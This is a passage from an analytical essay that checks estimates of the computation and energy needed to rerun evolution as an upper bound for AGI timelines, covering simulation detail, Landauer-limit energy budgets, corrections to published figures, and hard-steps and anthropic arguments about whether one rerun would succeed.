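*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* produces a far larger number. Because DNA is what evolves, the essay takes molecules as the appropriate level of detail and tries to count every atom involved. It starts from 10 billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second:

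10^10 people × 10^28 atoms × 10^6 × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The essay gives 10^40 atoms and a total of 10^70 FLOP, but multiplying its factors gives 10^44 atoms and 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also give 10^60 and attribute the larger total to a typo. The correction reduces the gap between this estimate and Cotra's from about thirty orders of magnitude to nineteen.

The essay concedes that one operation per second is much too little for an atom, since an atom responds continuously to all the atoms around it. Programs that follow individual atoms usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^-15 seconds, because bonded atoms vibrate almost that fast. Even one operation per step would require 10^15 FLOP/s per atom and raise the total to 10^75 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt add that in quantum-mechanical simulations, the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms because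 the program must account for interactions between them.

The other factors are no better supported. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in every person had a bearing on intelligence. The 10^44 atoms would have roughly a two-thousandth of the mass of the oceans, so the estimate doesn't cover the whole planet. It also depends heavily on the level of detail. According to the essay, simulating cells might be enough. A human body has about 3 × 10^13 cells, so simulating cells instead of atoms, still at one operation per second each, reduces the total to 3 × 10^45 FLOP. That rate is as unrealistic for a cell as for an atom, but the change of unit alone lowers the estimate by more than fourteen orders of magnitude.

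No computer on Earth could simulate the world atom by atom, since simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion about complete microphysical accuracy. The figure of 10^60 is useful mainly as an estimate of what a simulation that left nothing out would require. It is not evidence that intelligence depends on such fine detail.

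### A copy of nature or a purpose-built test

In *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would require a complex, Earth-like environment, a range of possible brain designs comparable to the one evolution explored, and simulated sensors and limbs to connect the brains to the environment. Judging by the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect building such a world to hold up AI research, but she thought running it could take a significant fraction of the total computation.

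She gave no figure for the fraction, which greatly affects the total. If the environment takes half of all the computation, the total is twice the computation for the brains alone. At 99 percent, it is a hundred times that amount, as in the example of the worms with bodies at 10^6 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom expect the environment to be much less of a burden. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that mimics nature most closely. Natural selection favoured very fast instincts and finely tuned eyesight along with intelligence, whereas engineers could design a world that favours abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. AI programs already work in very simple surroundings, such as game tournaments and systems for proving theorems. Shulman and Bostrom also find it plausible that a good test could measure an agent's competence with far fewer operations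 than simulating its brain for a natural lifespan would take.

A shorter test reduces the computation needed for both the brains and their environment, because the computer simulates fewer seconds of each, so it has little effect on which needs more. A simpler world reduces the environment's share of the computation. If engineers also find simpler neurons that work, that share rises again.

The game of Go partly supports Shulman and Bostrom. Keeping track of the board takes almost no computation. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and its successor skipped the imitation. Much of the difficulty came from the opponent, which was another copy of the program. Cotra suggested that in richer worlds, too, copies of the same AI could play all the other intelligent agents. However, the Go programs could only play Go, and a population of copies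 may be a poor substitute for the many species that evolved alongside one another in nature.

Animals in the real world also face consequences that take years to arrive. Short tasks that need little computation could instead reward tricks that work only in those tasks. Designers can add longer and more varied challenges, but they have to know which ones matter. This is a particular problem for this method, because its great attraction is that it might work without any understanding of intelligence. Designers who lack that understanding will find it harder to tell which parts of nature they can safely omit.

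Shulman and Bostrom argue convincingly against copying nature molecule by molecule. Nobody has given a reason why a mind could evolve only in a world with accurate chemistry, and leaving out that chemistry would cut the computation immensely. Their case for very simple worlds is weaker, since it rests on what seems plausible and on programs with narrow abilities. For worlds between those extremes, Lin reasonably expects that the environment could take a large share of the computation, especially if the search has to begin with small-brained animals.

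### How researchers could find out how much detail is enough

Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligence, then calculating what it would cost to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about twenty hours on the problem and gave up. They couldn't tell how costs would grow in a world with far more interactions than any existing simulation, and they made little progress in finding the least detailed world that would suffice. One idea was to include only the detail that humans, or an ancestor with sharper senses, could perceive. But such a world would leave out microbes, which no animal sees, even though they affect which animals survive.

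Their more basic objection was that Cotra's estimate is an anchor because it is based on something that happened, while an estimate for the smallest sufficient world would require guessing what evolution could have done without. That is a good reason not to call the second estimate an evolution anchor, but someone planning a search would still need it, because they wouldn't want to pay for a larger world than the search requires.

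Experiments could replace some of the guessing. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* describes a small experiment of roughly the right kind, in which Gupta and his colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated creatures in several environments. They took the ten best from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight tasks. Bodies that had evolved in more complex environments generally did better. This suggests a demanding world is worth simulating, but the environments differed in the challenges they set, not in how finely the program calculated the physics. Simulating hills and obstacles need not take much more computation than simulating flat ground.

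A more direct experiment would evolve the same kind of agent in worlds of increasing physical detail, then test all the agents on the same unfamiliar problems. The researchers would have to give each world the same total computation, because finer physics leaves less for additional agents or longer runs. If the test results stopped improving beyond a certain level of detail, a cost estimate could reasonably assume that level. The researchers would then need to repeat the comparison with larger brains, because a world rich enough for an insect-sized brain may leave a larger one with nothing more to learn.

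## What do energy and physics say about the bill?

Energy offers a partly separate check on the estimates based on neurons and simulated worlds. Ordinary computers turn energy into heat with every operation, and scientists know how much sunlight the Earth absorbs far more accurately than how many nematodes live on it. Dividing the planet's energy supply by the energy of one operation gives an upper limit on how much computing evolution can have done. Multiplying a total in FLOP by the energy a chip uses per FLOP gives the energy needed to rerun evolution.

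### The Landauer limit

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it held before, so that two possible pasts lead to the same present. The laws of thermodynamics allow this only if the device releases some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer published the minimum in 1961:

energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) calculates that one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple one metre, is enough for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

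The limit applies to erasures, and one FLOP on a conventional chip involves many of them. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that one FLOP takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid the limit by erasing nothing.

Brains may also do some of their work reversibly. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a maximum of 3 × 10^21 bit erasures per second for a brain running on about 10 watts (a watt is one joule per second). But a network of 10^11 neurons, each switching ten times a second, might have to erase as few as 10^12 bits per second. A brain's power supply is therefore a poor guide to how many bits it erases.

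### From sunlight to 10^45 FLOP

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, treated the whole Earth as one computer. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The planet absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates about the same amount back into space. Erdil began with a temperature of 3 kelvins, close to that of empty space, at which erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules:

4 × 10^24 joules ÷ 3 × 10^-23 joules ≈ 10^47 erasures a year

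He then reduced this figure for four reasons:

| Reason | Reduction (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins | 2 |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 2 to 3 |

Together the reductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. He gives the same total in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question he posted on the forum LessWrong, and considers it big enough to be safe.

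The correction for temperature is simple physics, but the others are judgements. Erdil's 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP fit the 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP that Ho and his co-authors estimated, but Erdil was one of those co-authors, so the two estimates aren't independent. The human brain is a better check on how far real systems are from the limit. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, made for Open Philanthropy, was 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A machine at the Landauer limit that needed 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP would perform 3.5 × 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per joule. That is 7,000 to 70,000 times as many as the brain, close to the four to five orders of magnitude that Erdil allowed.

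A commenter on Erdil's question objected that the Landauer bound ignores wiring. The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that this matters because brains and chips consist mostly of connections, and a signal loses energy along every stretch of wire. In his reply in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil agreed that the bound is very loose. He preferred it because a loose bound is easier to defend for a physical process that nobody understands well, and he had already allowed about five orders of magnitude for the difference. That answer is good enough for an estimate of the past, which doesn't depend on why brains use more than the minimum, but the reason matters for future computers. If wiring sets the practical limit, engineers can't get close to the Landauer bound.

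### Using the efficiency of a body or a brain

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of people. They reasoned that a human turns energy into computation better than the average joule of sunlight does, since about half of all sunlight never reaches the ground. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy per FLOP. One version uses everything a person eats and the other only what the brain consumes. The brain takes about 20 percent of a person's calories, according to the Santa Fe Institute, so the second version should give about five times as much computation. Their results, in FLOP, were:

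| Source of the energy per FLOP | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6.19 × 10^35 | 6.19 × 10^41 | 6.19 × 10^46 |
| Human body | 1.79 × 10^35 | 1.79 × 10^37 | 1.67 × 10^40 |
| Human brain | 1.73 × 10^36 | 8.67 × 10^37 | 6.07 × 10^40 |

From the upper bound for the body they concluded that the evolution anchor should fall from 10^41 to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. But Erdil's energy budget leads to a very different answer:

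4 × 10^24 joules a year × 10^9 years × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

That is about three million times their upper bound for the brain and two billion times their best guess.

Both best guesses for the computation work out to 1.7 × 10^24 joules. The first is 8.67 × 10^37 FLOP at 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The second is 1.79 × 10^37 FLOP at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, the efficiency of a body that burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 97 watts. At Erdil's rate, the Earth absorbs 1.7 × 10^24 joules in about five months.

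Ahuja and Schmidt most likely calculated one year's energy and never multiplied it by a billion. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1.73 × 10^17 watts. Their report treats a billion years as 10^16 seconds, so one year is 10^7 seconds. Sunlight delivers 1.73 × 10^24 joules in that time, which matches the figure behind both best guesses. The upper bound in the Landauer row, 6.19 × 10^46, also fits this explanation because it is close to Erdil's uncorrected 10^47 for a single year. His uncorrected figure for a billion years would be 10^56.

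Restoring the factor of a billion raises the best guesses to about 2 × 10^46 FLOP for the body and 9 × 10^46 for the brain. The brain figure is still about half of 2 × 10^47, mainly because Ahuja and Schmidt used too short a year. They published their summary as a draft, with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked, and its conclusion no longer holds after the correction. Assuming human efficiency gives a higher ceiling than Erdil's 10^45 because it counts all the sunlight as food for human brains. If only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy contributed to evolution, as Erdil assumed, the ceiling falls from 2 × 10^47 to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, and the two methods agree.

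### The energy that living things captured

Food sets a tighter limit than sunlight. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, estimated how much energy photosynthesis has captured. He used 3,000 exajoules (EJ, or 10^18 joules) a year since plants spread across the land 390 million years ago, and 1,500 EJ a year for the three billion years before that, when nearly all photosynthesis happened in the sea. The total is 5.7 × 10^12 EJ, of which about 2 × 10^12 EJ was captured in the last billion years. If all of that had fed brains as efficient as ours, they could have performed about 10^44 FLOP.

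Cotra's 10^41 is a thousandth of this ceiling, so the food supply gives no reason to reject it. But if each of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons used as much power as a human neuron, about 2 × 10^-10 watts, together they would need 2 × 10^15 watts, about twenty times what photosynthesis captures today. Either the neurons of insects and other small animals use far less power than ours, or there are fewer than 10^25 of them, a count that Shulman and Bostrom deliberately set high.

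Winfield also calculated a lower bound from our line of descent. He divided it into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids, and for each one multiplied the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the population and the number of generations. For hominids, he guessed a population of 1,000 over 400,000 generations. He gives a total of about 8,000 EJ, but all seven products are ten times too large for the numbers in his table. The correct total is about 790 EJ, little more than the energy the world now uses in a year. The estimate leaves out every species that branched off, including the plants and insects our ancestors ate, and Winfield thinks nobody can ever know how much of that life was necessary.

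### Winfield's estimate for a computer

Winfield estimated the energy artificial evolution would take by starting with a robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons. He thought a typical search, which tests 100 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, would take a workstation ten hours and use 9,000 kilojoules (kJ). His formula for total energy has the same form as the one for total computation, but replaces the computation per test with e, the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He then scaled e by the number of synapses. The worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is not much larger than his controller, has about 5,000 synapses, and a human has 10^14 to 10^15. He therefore estimated that e would be 10^10 to 10^12 times greater for a creature of human complexity. He thought even this might be too low, because more complex creatures take longer to test.

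Winfield's (2014) blog post *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* put the energy needed at about 10^14 kJ, or 0.1 EJ, for each creature. He multiplied this by a million to cover the generations, the individuals in each generation, the other species that have to evolve alongside them, and restarts after failed runs. He called that factor very optimistic. The total was 100,000 EJ, nearly 200 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ a year. World energy supply exceeded 600 EJ in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), so the same total would equal less than 170 years of supply at that rate.

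However, Winfield seems to have counted the tests twice. Multiplying 9,000 kJ by 10^10 gives 9 × 10^13 kJ, almost exactly his figure for one creature, but 9,000 kJ was the energy used by all 100,000 tests together. One test used 0.09 kJ. Multiplying that by 10^10 to 10^12 gives 9 × 10^8 to 9 × 10^10 kJ per creature, so a million creatures would take between 1 and 90 EJ. The larger amount is about eight weeks of world energy use.

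A separate calculation supports the correction. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a computer would need 10^9 kJ to perform the 10^24 FLOP of a thirty-year human life. This is close to the low end of the corrected range.

The corrected total is small mainly because a million tests is very few. Winfield's toy search needed a tenth as many to evolve just 100 neurons. Simulating a million human lives would take 10^30 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. With a billion tests, the corrected estimate would be 900 to 90,000 EJ, and the upper end would nearly match Winfield's original total. Nobody knows how many tests a search would need, so his estimate doesn't show that the energy is prohibitive.

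### The energy for 10^41 FLOP

The evolution anchor is a fixed amount of computation, so the energy it requires depends only on hardware efficiency. Sharma uses 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026, after allowing for cooling, data movement and idle processors. Manufacturers' peak figures are higher. NVIDIA specifies 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s of four-bit training arithmetic for a 100-megawatt data centre with its Rubin chips, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Scientific simulations often need much higher numerical precision, at which the supercomputer El Capitan achieves 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule.

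The table shows the energy needed for 10^41 FLOP at each efficiency. The comparisons use 600 EJ for a year of world energy use and Erdil's figure of 4 × 10^24 joules for a year of sunlight.

| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Energy (joules) | World energy use | Sunlight absorbed by Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, high precision | 5.9 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 2.8 billion years | 420,000 years |
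| AI hardware in 2026, sustained | 10^12 | 10^29 | 170 million years | 25,000 years |
| Rubin, four-bit peak | 1.4 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^27 | 12 million years | 1,800 years |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^27 | 3.3 million years | 500 years |
| Estimated limit of present chip technology, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 570,000 years | 86 years |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins, 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 | 50 to 500 years | 3 to 26 days |

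At the sustained efficiency of 2026, the computation would use more energy than the Sun emits in four minutes. With Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons, which would require 3 × 10^44 FLOP, every entry in the last three columns would be 3,000 times larger.

Better chips will reduce the energy needed, but probably not by enough. AI hardware has become about 40 percent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50 percent chance that present chip technology will stop improving before it is 200 times as efficient as the H100, an AI processor that performs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. They calculate that chips at the estimated limit, supplied with all the world's energy for a year, could perform about 10^35 FLOP, which is ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4 but only a millionth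 of the evolution anchor. They expect anything larger to need radically different hardware, such as adiabatic circuits, which recover much of the energy that ordinary switches turn into heat.

Even at the Landauer limit, with 100 erasures per FLOP, a year of the world's current energy use would power only 2 × 10^39 FLOP. Cooling the machine to a few kelvins wouldn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder chips saved. Performing 10^41 FLOP in a year would therefore require reversible hardware, far fewer erasures per FLOP, or vastly more energy than the world now uses.

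### Why simulating nature can take more than nature used

Erdil's 10^45 is an upper limit only on the computation that nature did. A rerun could need more, because a simulation can take more energy than the process it copies. Ahuja and Schmidt therefore warn that even the Earth's whole energy budget might not be enough to reproduce what happened on Earth.

A real human neuron uses about 2 × 10^-10 watts, but the power needed to simulate one depends on how detailed the model is. On hardware that gets 10^12 FLOP per joule, the simple neuron model from Shulman and Bostrom's estimate needs about five times as much power as the real neuron, a Hodgkin-Huxley model about 6,000 times as much, and a multicompartment model 5 to 50 million times as much. A computer has to calculate the currents that simply flow through a real cell's membrane, and the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how many operations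 that takes.

This also explains how most of Shulman and Bostrom's range can lie above the 10^44 FLOP that the food supply would allow. Their larger totals are the operations a computer would need to imitate neurons in detail, not operations the animals performed.

Carlsmith considered an argument that does use the brain's energy to estimate the computation needed to match it, and he put it to a physicist, Professor Kaplan, in an interview for Open Philanthropy. On 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 10^22 bits a second, so a computer probably wouldn't need more than 10^22 FLOP/s to do the same tasks. This limit applies to doing the tasks, which a program could do without copying the brain's physics. A search that used such programs might stay within nature's total. But somebody would have to find the programs first, and in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*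 (2020), Wolpert said that researchers have almost no idea how the brain's computation works.

Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, goes further and conjectures that simulating any complex system in a non-trivial way takes more energy than the system itself uses. By his figures, the Go champion Lee Sedol burned about 170 kilocalories in a two-hour match, and AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy to beat him. But AlphaGo played Go without simulating Lee. Winfield also estimates that a simulated worm uses 9 joules an hour, about 2,000 times what a real one uses. He got that rate by dividing the 90 joules used in one test by the ten hours the whole search took. If each test covered a minute of simulated life, the rate would be 5,400 joules an hour, more than a million times the real worm's.

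The conjecture is too strong as a general law. At El Capitan's efficiency, the Earth Simulator's weather program would use less than a million joules to simulate a day of the global atmosphere, while the Earth absorbs about 10^22 joules of sunlight in a day. The program can use so little energy because its model is coarse. Simulating every atom would take 10^60 FLOP, which exceeds even the 10^56 erasures that Erdil's method allows before any of his corrections.

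## Would one rerun be enough?

The estimates so far give the price of a single run. Runs can fail, though, and whoever pays for the search has to pay for the failures too:

expected computation = computation per run ÷ probability that a run succeeds

If one run in ten produced human-level intelligence, the search would take ten runs on average, and a 90 percent chance of success would require 22. At the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP per run, 22 runs would take about 2 × 10^42 FLOP. The factor of a million in Winfield's energy estimate included restarts after failed runs, but he gave no separate figure for them.

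A run can fail because its population dies out or gets stuck with a mediocre design. Programmers can measure how often that happens for small problems, but the only run known to have produced human-level intelligence is the Earth's. Its success is much weaker evidence than it seems that a rerun would succeed.

### Why Earth's success proves so little

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth, but that does not show that they are about equally difficult. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so finding it here is evidence that it is fairly easy. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as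 the first.

The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because nobody lives on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two extreme cases. In "Non-hard Intelligence", evolution has a smooth path to human-level brains, and they evolve on most planets with life. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that such brains evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

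The two cases require very different amounts of computation, and the gap between them is far larger than all the uncertainty about neurons and simulated worlds. If more than half of all runs succeed, a search takes fewer than two runs on average, so at 10^41 FLOP per run the expected total is less than 2 × 10^41. If one run in 10^1000 succeeds, the expected total is 10^1041 FLOP. Even the largest engineering saving Shulman and Bostrom mention, 25 orders of magnitude, would only reduce that to 10^1016.

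### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Whether our existence alone favours the easy case depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

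Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each person should reason as if randomly chosen from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in rooms 1 to 10, but after tails only 1 percent of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

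The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of tails. The low room number then favours heads by the same factor, and the two cancel.

| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after seeing it |
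|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to planets instead of rooms. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is easy or hard. Under SSA, our existence therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Under SIA, it multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because that many times more planets would have observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts SIA would have to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false, even if their other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

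Shulman makes SIA more intuitive by imagining a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random phone number if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should strongly suspect tails. But a person who gets no call can notice that, whereas a person who never exists can't notice anything. SIA also has implications that many people find absurd. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it after applying SIA.

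SIA also doesn't show that one rerun would be enough. Advanced civilisations might run simulations containing people with our experiences, and the number of such people would depend on how much of the universe those civilisations claimed. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of it, making them more common adds few such people. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that, even under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. SIA would still rule out a multiplier of 10^1000, but not one of a thousand. A planner who doesn't want to rely on SIA when setting the budget needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see.

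### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Our existence guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line of descent, so clever animals in other lines are evidence about how easily it evolves. Shulman and Bostrom develop Moravec's example of the octopus, whose last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses use tools, remember what they learn and communicate by sight. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in tool use and sense of number.

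Evolution therefore produced learning, memory and tool use several times from the same modest starting point. Getting from the first nervous systems to something like a crow probably did not take extraordinary luck.

It leaves three other places where luck could have entered. One is the common ancestor. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, and all these animals inherited theirs. Eyes show how much an ancestor can contribute. They evolved separately in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestor's neurons may likewise have made large brains possible, and that feature may have been extremely unlikely.

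Earth could also have been unusually favourable, with the right geology or few large meteor impacts. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely to be much of a problem for AI designers, since they can choose the conditions in a simulated world.

The remaining possibility is the step from clever animals to people. No other living species has human-level intelligence, and a crow's brain may work in a way that can't be extended that far, just as a program that plays excellent chess can't be turned into a scientist. Humans may have kept rivals from evolving since then by taking over the niche and helping to drive other hominids extinct, but that doesn't explain why no species reached our level earlier.

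Which of these is right matters a great deal for a rerun. Engineers can dissect living nervous systems and copy the useful features of neurons. If they copy the right ones, luck in the common ancestor need not raise the cost of a rerun. For the step to human intelligence, their only comparable model is the human brain, and a search that started from simulated worms would have to make that step by itself.

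### What the timing of evolution suggests

The dates of evolutionary events also provide evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took roughly half the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the two periods should be so similar, since biology and the burning of the Sun seemed unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that on the few planets where it does evolve, it tends to appear late in the time available.

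Carter attributed the delay to a small number of "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet remains habitable. In the simplest version, the steps must happen in order, and each has a constant, tiny chance of happening each year. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequences with an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take little time, and the other three take about a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about a quarter of an hour in these cases, because we hear only about people who happened to open it quickly.

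The time left over at the end is also about as long as one of the gaps between hard locks. Earth offers such a gap, since it is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of each step as:

date of step m = m × habitable period ÷ (number of steps + 1)

With four steps and a habitable period of 5.6 billion years, the steps fall on average at about 1.1, 2.2, 3.4 and 4.5 billion years, the last of which is the present, though individual planets vary widely. The chance of completing n steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so among planets that succeed, a fraction 0.8^n do so in the first 80 percent of the habitable period. For seven steps that is 21 percent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. For a hundred steps it is about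 one in five billion.

The timing thus counts against long sequences of improbable steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But we can't tell from the number of hard steps how hard they are. With two hard steps, the chance of intelligence evolving could be one in a thousand or one in 10^1000, and the dates would look the same.

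The evidence also leaves open how common dead ends are. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into a human-level brain, and the first form to appear might occupy every niche and block the alternatives. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, yet the history of those that did would look ordinary. A rerun could get stuck in the same way, although engineers could at least restart it if they recognised the problem.

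### Recent disputes about the hard steps

Geologists and biologists had paid little attention to Carter's argument until recently. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The paper examines the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex (eukaryotic) cells, of multicellular animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are fairly evenly spaced, about 840 million years apart on average, which looks like good support for Carter's argument.

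However, an event can look unique without being improbable. In their 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues describe an amoeba, *Paulinella*, that acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria only about 100 million years ago. Biologists had widely thought that this kind of merger happened just once, more than a billion years earlier, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise them as a second case. The first organisms to make a breakthrough may also prevent others from repeating it, by occupying the niche or changing the planet.

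Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow build-up of oxygen. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and that the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. On this view, humans arrived soon after the planet became fit for them. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

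Watson defends the model but accepts that the environment caused delays. Photosynthesis, for instance, began roughly half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. He adds up such delays to about 1.5 billion years, during which the next step could not happen, and changes the formula for the last step accordingly:

date of last step = (number of steps × habitable period + total delay) ÷ (number of steps + 1)

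If the habitable period is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80 percent of the way through it, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. His candidates are photosynthesis, probably complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes the human traits because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

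Astronomers may be able to test the two views. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, whereas Watson predicts that such planets are very rare. But the test mostly concerns photosynthesis, which a computer simulation can leave out. Finding oxygen on many planets would weaken the case that one of Watson's steps was hard, without showing that the step to humans was easy.

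Similarly, the oxygen explanation accounts for the absence of humans during the first 91 percent of Earth's history, but not for why they took another 400 million years to appear. Mills and colleagues respond by questioning how special humans are. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals, and suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives. Precursors make a smooth path to human intelligence more plausible, but they don't establish how often evolution would complete it.

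### How much to add for luck

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil begins with the pessimistic view that the anchor should be divided by the probability of success, which could be almost anything. A commenter, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom), replied that running many separate searches is much less useful than running one for longer. Each short run has to complete every hard step from the beginning, while a long run keeps the steps it has already completed.

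Erdil turned this into a number with the help of Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", civilisations that spread through space and visibly change the regions they occupy. Hanson estimates that such civilisations start about a billion light-years apart. Erdil reckons that a volume of that size contains about 10^20 planets, so each planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing one in ten billion years. With N hard steps, making a run k times as long multiplies its chance of success by k^N. To bring the chance close to even, k^N has to be about 10^20, which gives:

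k = 10^(20/N)

A run that lasts k times as long takes k times as much computation. The table applies this to the evolution anchor.

| Number of hard steps | Extra computation (orders of magnitude) | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

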